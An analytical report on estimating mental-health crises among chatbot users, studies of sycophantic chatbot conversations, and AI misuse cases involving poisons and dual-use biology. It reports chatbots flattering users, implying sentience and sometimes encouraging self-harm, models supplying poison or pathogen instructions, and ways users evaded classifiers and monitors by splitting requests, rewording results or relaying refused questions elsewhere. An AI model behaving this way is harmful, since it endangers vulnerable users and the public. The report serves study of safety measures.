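An estimate of this kind starts with a taxonomy, a written guide to what counts. For psychosis, the taxonomy has to distinguish a person who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts from a novelist writing such a character. A classifier then applies the taxonomy to a sample of conversations. Clinicians label some of the same conversations to measure how often the classifier is wrong, and the company adjusts the estimated rate to correct for those errors.

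OpenAI said it wrote taxonomies, had outside mental health experts review them, and analysed a statistical sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It did not publish the sample's size or the classifier's error rates.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 of its models' replies as desirable or undesirable. It reported that they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. These figures measure agreement about the models' replies, so they are only weak evidence of whether clinicians would agree that a user's messages show signs of psychosis.

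Even for replies, 74% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes agreement due to chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 74% and chance agreement of 68%, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each clinician approved only half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as fair.

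A larger problem is that the condition is rare. Suppose 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 people in a sample of 1 million. A classifier that catches 90% of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it adds about 999 false positives. The company then has 1,629 flagged users, or 0.16% of the sample, which is more than twice the true rate, and only 39% of the flags are correct.

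With a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 10,600 people, and only 6% of them would be real cases. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only 7 people in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.07% if no user had any symptoms. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to that of testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

A company that knows its classifier's errors can correct for them:

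true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate)

In the first example, this gives (0.00163 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.07% again. But the company needs to know the false-positive rate very precisely for this correction to be useful. If it knew only that the rate was between 0.05% and 0.15%, the corrected estimate could be anything from about 0.01% to 0.13%.

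Counting users instead of messages makes false positives more likely, because each message a user sends is another chance to trigger one. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, a person who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week. Errors alone would then push the estimate above 0.07% if it counted every user with a flagged message.

The classifier in the first example also misses 70 cases among the roughly 998,000 people it does not flag, so a clinician would have to review about 14,000 of those people to find one missed case. If clinicians checked 3,000 and found no cases, the rate in the unflagged group could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, which is more than the whole original estimate.

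OpenAI's figures could therefore be too high or too low, and the company warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved. Some mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. However, that range covers everyone who is vulnerable, while OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of an emergency in a given week.

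Other people then included the estimates in their own statistics. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count cases in a public database of AI incidents, the total for chatbots and self-harm rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement and the other about harmful chatbot characters. A company that publishes an estimate can look far more dangerous in such a count than one that publishes nothing.

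### Did ChatGPT cause the distress?

The percentages do not show how ChatGPT affected these people's mental health. Some of them would have been psychotic or suicidal even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were already unwell. It may have made some of them worse and helped others. Comparing the rates with those in the general population would not show its effect either, because a flagged message is not a diagnosis and ChatGPT's users differ from other people in age and many other ways.

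Mental health care is often expensive and hard to get, which gives people in distress a reason to try a chatbot. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) also describes how people who start using a chatbot for work can drift into asking it for personal advice. Anecdotal reports suggest that some people with no history of mental illness have developed delusions while using chatbots.

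OpenAI had studied the subject with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the April update. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already unhappy may have used it more.

An A/B test could give better evidence, because it assigns people to versions of the model at random. Suppose 0.07% of people using the old version show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and a new version raises this to 0.105%. With 100,000 people in each group, the company would expect about 70 cases in the first and 105 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The company would still have to rule out the possibility that the new version only led people to reveal more. OpenAI's October post did not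 include such a comparison, and its before-and-after figures all described ChatGPT's replies.

### The retrained model

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 clinicians. The company reported that replies falling short of its standards became 65–80% less common, and it measured the change in three ways.

| Subject | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, August then October |
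|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer bad replies | 39% fewer | 27% good, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50%, then 97% |

The results from real traffic are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI gave only the relative change for them. A 65% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

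The automated tests exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. An old model will score low on questions chosen because it failed them, and almost any different model will look better. The tests for psychosis and emotional reliance did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version.

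The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the replies improved, because people judged the replies. They also show a smaller improvement, even though they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. On these deliberately difficult conversations, the new model still gave about half as many undesirable replies as GPT-4o, or somewhat more than half.

Some users found the safer model colder and disliked it. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company was again under pressure to improve a measure that had helped the sycophantic update pass in April.

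### Later figures

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the rates of distress. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. If the rates from 2025 still held, a billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning. But a different model and mix of users could easily have changed the rates.

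MentalHealthBench is a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations with scoring criteria written by more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the conversations, and topics do not appear in the same proportions as in ChatGPT use, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare models, but not to estimate how many users are in distress. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade the answers.

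OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report in *The Wall Street Journal*. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 63% of conversations with 100 replies would still contain at least one violation. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the share would be lower.

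Outside tests by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, also found progress. The tests simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulations realistic by giving Transluce anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still responded poorly to role-play and creative writing about suicide.

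In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the teenager stopped within five minutes of seeing it. Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so the reminder's effect is unclear without a comparison group that did not see it.

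On the same day, Common Sense Media reported that in its tests of more than a dozen accounts, ChatGPT's alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said some of its accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to activate.

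### Chat logs from people who reported harm

OpenAI can estimate how common distress is across all of ChatGPT, but its percentages don't show how a person's beliefs develop over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines complete chat logs shared by 19 people, or their families, after experiences they considered psychologically harmful. Some logs came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model was known.

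The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes applied to a message if they scored at least 7, but the most serious ones required at least 9.

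Moore and colleagues checked 560 of these decisions by hand. The model matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57). The researchers did not agree with one another much more than that, scoring 0.61 on a similar scale. Agreement between the model and the researchers varied widely by code, and for claims about the chatbot's own abilities it was hardly better than chance.

Two researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. If users wrote half of all the messages, the 12 false flags for suicidal thoughts amount to about 6 per 100,000 user messages. OpenAI estimated that 50 per 100,000 messages showed suicidal thoughts or intent, so errors at this rate would inflate such an estimate only slightly. The 51 false flags for violent thoughts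 amount to about 26 per 100,000 user messages. Errors at that rate would outnumber the real cases of any behaviour as rare as the signs of psychosis in OpenAI's estimate.

The chatbots constantly praised and affirmed their users. They attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant started using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a living version of a character.

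Some of these behaviours reinforced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message. The researchers point out that such talk could prolong a conversation, or could occur more often among people who were already deeply involved.

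When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. There were only 69 such messages, so 9.9% represents about seven cases. The paper gives two different figures for the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violence, a third in one place and 17% in another.

These percentages come from a sample in which everyone had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it cannot show whether flattery is more common in harmful conversations than in ordinary ones. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases, which would allow outsiders to make that comparison. They do not offer their codes as a way to identify delusional users.

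### Measuring the replies instead of the users

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Microsoft, assesses an AI's replies instead of judging its users. It argues that a company can observe what its AI writes but cannot observe psychological harm directly, because harm depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. The paper selects eight AI behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm and that a reader can recognise in a single reply.

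Four concern false claims to be like a person, with consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. In the others, the AI does one of the following:

- asks the user to stay because it needs them
- presents itself as better than human relationships
- promises to agree with the user whatever happens
- helps the user invade someone else's privacy

To train detectors, the researchers had a language model write prompts intended to provoke each behaviour and sent them to several AI models, which produced 47,062 replies. A language model judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority judgement became the label. One person checked 2,959 of these labels and agreed with 92.4%.

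The best detector worked in two steps. A simple classifier that needed little compute picked out suspicious replies, and a language model then judged only those. On human-labelled replies, the detector's average precision across the eight behaviours was 0.86, meaning that 86% of its flags were correct, and its average recall was 0.76, meaning that it found 76% of the real cases. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, the first step cut the number of judgements the language model made by 97.1%, which matters for a company with billions of replies to check.

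The precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the labelled replies to include many real cases. On conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the precision was about 76%. Role-play caused particular trouble, because lines such as stage directions can look like claims to have a body.

The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies from the people Moore and colleagues had studied, and 1.5% of 10,066 replies in WildChat. The WildChat figure is puzzling because the language model must confirm every flag in the two-step system, yet it flagged only 0.4% of the same replies when it checked all of them on its own.

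Once a behaviour had appeared in a reply, it was also between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next one. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for tracking flags over whole conversations, but it does not show that the behaviour escalates. If half the replies were flagged in one conversation out of ten, and none in the rest, the overall rate would be 5%. A flagged reply would then be followed by another half the time, which is ten times the overall rate, even if flags became no more frequent as the conversation went on.

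The approach suits a company that wants to repair its product. If a new model starts telling people that it will be lonely without them, the company can detect the change and retrain the model without diagnosing anyone. It also intrudes less on users, though an AI's reply often repeats what the user just told it. The researchers advise against using the flags to judge individual users, and say future work must establish which patterns predict harm.

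The detector can also miss problems that fall outside the eight behaviours it looks for. Ordinary flattery is not one of the eight, so the detector might not have flagged much of what was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. And if a person describes a plan to die and the AI responds well, the reply contains nothing to flag.

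## Requests to ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received usable instructions. OpenAI banned their accounts but did not tell the authorities, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). US law did not require the company to do so.

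The requests followed an upgrade to ChatGPT in summer 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Accounts of the *Journal*'s investigation differ on when users made the requests. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) places them in that summer, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have arrived since then. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian account, dates the most alarming examples to early 2026. OpenAI had released successors to GPT-5 by then, so some of the answers may have come from a later model.

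### Who said what

The *Journal* relied on current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, and on policy advisers and biological weapons researchers. Employees said some of the instructions were simple enough for a high school biology student. People familiar with the matter said experts in biology and terrorism had reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Outsiders cannot check either judgement without seeing the conversations.

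According to Antena 3's *WSJ*, another Romanian account, one user asked how to spread germs through the air and another how to make measles resistant to the vaccine. A third asked about ricin, a highly toxic poison. ChatGPT gave instructions in all three cases. Antena 3 reports that the third user later said they intended to kill their parents, but Mediafax reports only that the user said something about killing them.

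OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the requests concerned poisons. It also said it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions, tests every model before release, and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. Herald Business quotes a spokesperson saying the safeguards had become "significantly stronger". In these accounts, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes that some users received usable answers.

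The accounts also disagree about how often the safeguards worked. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says the safeguards blocked most of the requests, while Antena 3 describes the models as working largely without restrictions. Neither gives a figure, so the failure rate is unknown.

Such requests are extremely rare. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Antena 3. If 500 people each sent ten of these requests over a year, that would be about one prompt in 180 million. But "hundreds" includes only the people who were noticed, so it is a minimum.

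### OpenAI's safeguards at the release of GPT-5

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI expected its future models to pose a greater risk of helping people develop biological weapons. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice to cause severe biological harm, but had switched on extra safeguards anyway.

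GPT-5 received the same "High" rating for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model on 7 August, defines "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It describes GPT-5 as "on the cusp" of that ability. OpenAI chose the rating mainly to prepare for later, more capable versions.

GPT-5 consisted of several models. A fast one answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled harder ones, and a program called a router chose between them. The "High" rating and the biology safeguards applied to the reasoning model and its smaller version.

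OpenAI first trained these models to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. It then added a two-stage automatic check to every conversation. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and passed it to a monitor, a reasoning model that checked whether the answer was safe to show the user. Automated systems and experts in biological threats also looked for accounts to ban. In extreme cases, OpenAI might also notify the police.

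The company published these results for the safeguards:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Model alone, on hard prompts by biology specialists | 92.1% of answers safe (82.9% for o3, an earlier model) |
| Model alone, on difficult prompts resembling real traffic | 95.7% safe (89.9% for o3) |
| Biology classifier | Caught 96.0% of biology conversations; 73.7% of its flags were correct |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |
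| 19 biologists with PhDs, working about 380 hours in all | 46 reports of possible ways past the safeguards, 3 of which yielded practically useful information |
| Outside testers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan | 277 successes in 28,367 attempts |

Layers help because a dangerous answer has to get past all of them. If the classifier and monitor make mistakes independently, together they catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838). The model alone gave an unsafe answer to 7.9% of the specialists' prompts. If a fifth of those answers got past the checks, about 1.6% of these very hard prompts would result in the user seeing a dangerous answer.

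The true figure could be higher, because the layers probably do not fail independently. Wording that makes a dangerous request look like ordinary research could get past both the model and the monitor. The figure could also be lower, because OpenAI had filled the monitor's test with borderline cases and cases an earlier version had missed. The classifier and monitor results came from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, which the company did not repeat for GPT-5.

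OpenAI reported that the monitor would have blocked all three of the biologists' most useful answers. It also reviewed 60 of the answers from Gray Swan's testers and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not really violations. By the rule of three, zero misses in 58 real cases is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public details, found one way past every layer. OpenAI said it was fixing the weakness, and that anyone trying to develop such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

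### What happened after release

The bans fit OpenAI's prediction that it would find people who got past the other safeguards. The company had expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, giving it time to act. No published account of the *Journal*'s investigation links any of these users to an attack. However, a banned user still has any answers already received and can continue with another company's model. OpenAI could ban only the people it found, and the published accounts do not show how quickly it acted.

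The usable answers are harder to reconcile with the tests. The published results implied that a few dangerous answers would get past the model's training and that the monitor would stop nearly all of them. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, some still reached users. The monitor may have missed them, but there are other possible explanations.

OpenAI built the safeguards mainly for what it calls high-risk dual-use biology, which covers help with biological agents that reproduce themselves, such as viruses. Poisons do not reproduce, and a question about a chemical poison might not have looked enough like biology for the classifier to pass it to the monitor. OpenAI's general rules against harmful advice would still have applied. The company also prioritized biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more damage. That is a reasonable way to prevent the worst outcome,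 but most of the requests were about poisons.

Some of the answers may also have come from the fast model, which handled most questions. The system card describes monitoring of all traffic to the reasoning models, but does not describe the same two checks for the fast model. The accounts of the investigation do not identify which model gave which answer. An answer from the fast model, or from a successor to GPT-5, would still be a failure of ChatGPT, but it would not contradict the published test results.

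OpenAI's system card refers to a test in which novices could not get significant help past the safeguards by asking for dangerous information a little at a time. This result needs careful comparison with what OpenAI employees later said. An employee who calls an answer easy to follow is judging its clarity, and a student might understand every step but still be unable to carry them out.

### The lowered rating

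According to The Decoder's summary of the *Journal* report, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers since the model's release. The accounts of the investigation give no reason for the change.

OpenAI could have had a good reason to lower GPT-5's rating. It had rated the model "High" as a precaution, without clear evidence that the model met the threshold, and further testing might have shown that it did not. The rating measures a model's capabilities, so an answer that breaks the rules doesn't necessarily justify a "High" rating, because the information may be of little practical help to a novice. But if experts did judge some answers both accurate and easy to follow, OpenAI had a reason to look again before lowering the rating.

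The new rating is also unclear. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI had stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk to concentrate on its two higher levels, "high" and "critical". A model that fell below "high" therefore had no named rating. The "high" rating triggers the special biology safeguards, so the change of rating could have allowed OpenAI to relax them, but the accounts do not establish whether it did.

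OpenAI's own public documents do not show the change. OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026 but left the "High" rating in place, and it was still publishing that wording in September. This does not disprove the *Journal*'s report, because a system card describes a model at release. In August 2026 OpenAI treated two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as "High" for biological and chemical risk.

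### What a single request proves

A request to ChatGPT for a poison recipe does not show why someone using the account made it. People familiar with similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok told the *Journal* that they could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots.

Some very alarming requests come from people trying to prevent attacks. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and received accurate instructions, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Esvelt packed the unassembled biological pieces in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting to demonstrate the danger. A reviewer who saw only the conversation could reasonably have thought Esvelt was planning an attack. A reviewer could also mistake a real attacker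 for a legitimate researcher, because a trained scientist with a hidden purpose can write like any other.

Asking how to make a poison is still evidence that a user may be dangerous. Suppose 500 people ask and 5 of them mean to use it. Each then has a 1% chance of being dangerous, far higher than an ordinary user's. But if the company reported all 500, it would send the police to 495 harmless people.

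What a user writes next can change the odds considerably. Suppose that 3 of the 5 dangerous users go on to mention someone they want to kill, and that 5 of the 495 harmless users do the same as a joke or for a story. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the remark = odds before × (share of dangerous users who make it / share of harmless users who make it)

Before the remark, the odds that a user is dangerous are 5 to 495. About 60% of dangerous users make the remark, compared with 1% of harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 60. That makes them 3 to 5, a probability of 38%. If the company reported only the eight people who made the remark, it would send the police to five harmless users and miss two dangerous ones.

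Nobody knows these shares, because companies rarely learn what a banned user intended and so have few confirmed cases to base an estimate on. OpenAI expected a real attacker to keep asking for weeks, but a determined tester would too, so persistence is also ambiguous evidence of intent.

OpenAI's standard for telling the police is an imminent and credible risk to others, and curiosity about a poison does not meet it. The ricin conversation comes much closer, because the user asked for a means of killing and then mentioned possible victims. If the user did state an intention to kill their parents, OpenAI should have reported it unless the rest of the conversation gave strong reason to think the statement was not serious.

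### The cost of refusing too much

OpenAI could prevent more dangerous answers by refusing anything that resembles a weapons question, but it would then refuse many legitimate researchers. A scientist studying how a virus spreads may need some of the same information as someone who wants to spread it. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology includes work on vaccines and medicines.

According to The Decoder, executives told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, because this could block health researchers. The published tests show that this concern had a basis, since 35.3% of the monitor's flags on hard cases were wrong. OpenAI accepted these errors to miss fewer dangerous conversations, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block safe ones.

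As with signs of psychosis, a much larger share of flags would be wrong in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 25 million biology prompts a day are dangerous. If the monitor caught 84 of them and wrongly blocked one harmless prompt in 1,000, about one blocked prompt in 300 would be dangerous.

Refusing some legitimate questions may be justified when the danger is an epidemic, since a researcher who is refused can usually find the information elsewhere. It is harder to justify for many questions about poisons, because parents, nurses and poison-control staff may need an answer quickly, and wrongly answering such a question would usually harm a few people at most.

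OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions instead of simply answering or refusing. These explain a subject in general terms but leave out details someone could act on. OpenAI also planned a programme to give vetted biodefence and life sciences organisations detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though still no help with weapons. This should work well for a large laboratory, but less well for a student or a small hospital that has not been vetted.

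### How dangerous the answers were

An accurate answer adds to the danger only if it helps someone do something they couldn't have done without it. Researchers call this extra help "uplift". Pearl suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and notes that most of the reported help from chatbots to violent people has been general advice and encouragement.

GPT-5 scored above the median expert (22.1%) on questions about what had gone wrong in virus experiments, but below the median expert (42%) on a test of correcting faulty versions of published laboratory procedures. Neither test required any laboratory work. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites scientists who doubt that chatbots alone make biological weapons easy to produce, because making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated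 practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The two groups had similar average scores for practical experience at the start, 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30. The tasks, which included growing cells, represented stages in making a virus, but participants did not make a dangerous virus.

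AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished. The result is compatible with AI raising the completion rate by roughly 6 percentage points, which would nearly double it.

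Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large benefit when novices worked only on computers. Novices using the internet alone had an accuracy of about 5%, while those who also had AI scored over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the accuracy was actually about three and a half times as high. AI gave no clear advantage on one test of long virology questions. The two studies are compatible if AI is better at helping people find an answer than at helping them carry out delicate physical work.

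Hong and colleagues' result may not hold for the models of late 2026, because newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a description or photograph, and people are getting more practice at using them. Only another laboratory trial could show how much difference this makes. The result also provides little evidence about people who already have training. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told the *Journal* that AI could help a lone attacker with some university biology to plan a small attack, and could give a well-funded terrorist group something like an expert adviser.

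Most of the requests to ChatGPT were about poisons, and the trial is least informative about those. Its participants failed mainly because working with cells and viruses is difficult, but poisoning someone can require far less skill.

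## Anthropic's investigations of weapons work and dual-use biology

Many of the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons said openly what they wanted, so a single message could be enough to raise a flag. A reviewer can learn much less from a virologist's request for help with a grant application. The research may be legitimate, and how worrying it is can depend on who is funding it, where it will take place and what else the account has been used for.

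Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes what the company's investigators found when they followed up such questions. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research and six of work on conventional weapons. The users in these cases had access to Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not to the more powerful Fable and Mythos.

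### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps:

1. **Detect.** Leads come from automated tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources.
2. **Investigate.** Staff work out what the user was doing and how.
3. **Attribute.** Where the evidence allows, they identify who is behind the activity.
4. **Disrupt.** Anthropic bans the accounts.
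5. **Strengthen.** Staff use what they learned to improve classifiers, policies and other safeguards.
6. **Share.** Anthropic passes findings to governments, other companies or the public when it considers them relevant.

A classifier can block an answer when someone asks for it. An investigation takes longer but covers more. It may start with one suspicious message and expand to earlier conversations, the institutions named in a user's documents, and other accounts that connect through the same servers.

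One Iranian operation, which used free Claude accounts to build software for spying on people inside Iran, shows why the wider view matters. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the project into small pieces that could each pass for ordinary web development.

Attribution is difficult partly because the account holder may not be the person asking the questions. In the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes a user with suspected links to the Chinese military whose questions were going to Claude, though the user believed they were using Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

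### The chikungunya grant application

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, and its ability to spread and evade the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

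The classifier had stopped every exchange about the application, so Anthropic could have closed the case. It looked further because the researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute, although the application suggested that they were civilians.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and normally sent their questions through a service that did not keep the content. However, its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service to build the platform. They described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals and built a feature that sent refused questions to a competitor's model.

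The block kept Claude from helping with the application, but the researchers may have got the same help from another model. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered biology questions towards more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

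The chikungunya research also continued. According to Anthropic, Claude had not helped with the original application, but it later helped edit the written results. These documents emphasised functions the altered virus had lost rather than gained. The new wording may have been accurate, but it was also less likely to trigger a classifier.

### Bird flu research on weaker models

The same month, Anthropic discovered a researcher using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. About half of people with confirmed infections have died, but the virus does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. The results could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but they could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The experiments also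 carried a risk of a laboratory accident.

Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to this account. The researcher seemed to work in a credible institution, and the plan was at a very early stage. But the researcher had reached Claude from an unsupported region with an anonymous email address, and their data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus, which made the plan more than a theoretical exercise.

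The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them went to Claude Sonnet 4 or, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of research. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Sonnet 4 had only the company's less extensive protections, which included training to refuse harmful requests. The company listed real-time classifiers only among the stronger protections for more capable models.

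Anthropic counts this as evidence that its safeguards work, since the safeguards pushed the researcher onto models that cannot do expert-level biology. It describes the help as mainly clerical, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the help included designing studies and prioritizing experiments. Anthropic may mean that the models did these things at a basic level, but checking this would require access to the conversations.

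### The poxvirus application that no classifier blocked

In another case, the warning signs were mostly about the account rather than biology. Its email address was randomly generated, and its logins came through servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to belong to a reseller, which passed on tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

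One customer spent about an hour with Claude Opus 5 drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, and statistical and contingency plans. The applicant, a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, planned to work with live viruses.

The proposal was to identify viral genes that shut down one of the body's defences, then confirm that deleting such a gene made the virus less harmful to mice. Because the aim was to weaken the virus, Claude helped and the classifier did not intervene. But knowing which gene disables a defence is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to do so.

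Such proposals are easy to misread. Gounder, a physician, summarises this one as an attempt to alter the viruses so they could "better dodge immune defenses", which is nearly the opposite of the experiment Anthropic describes.

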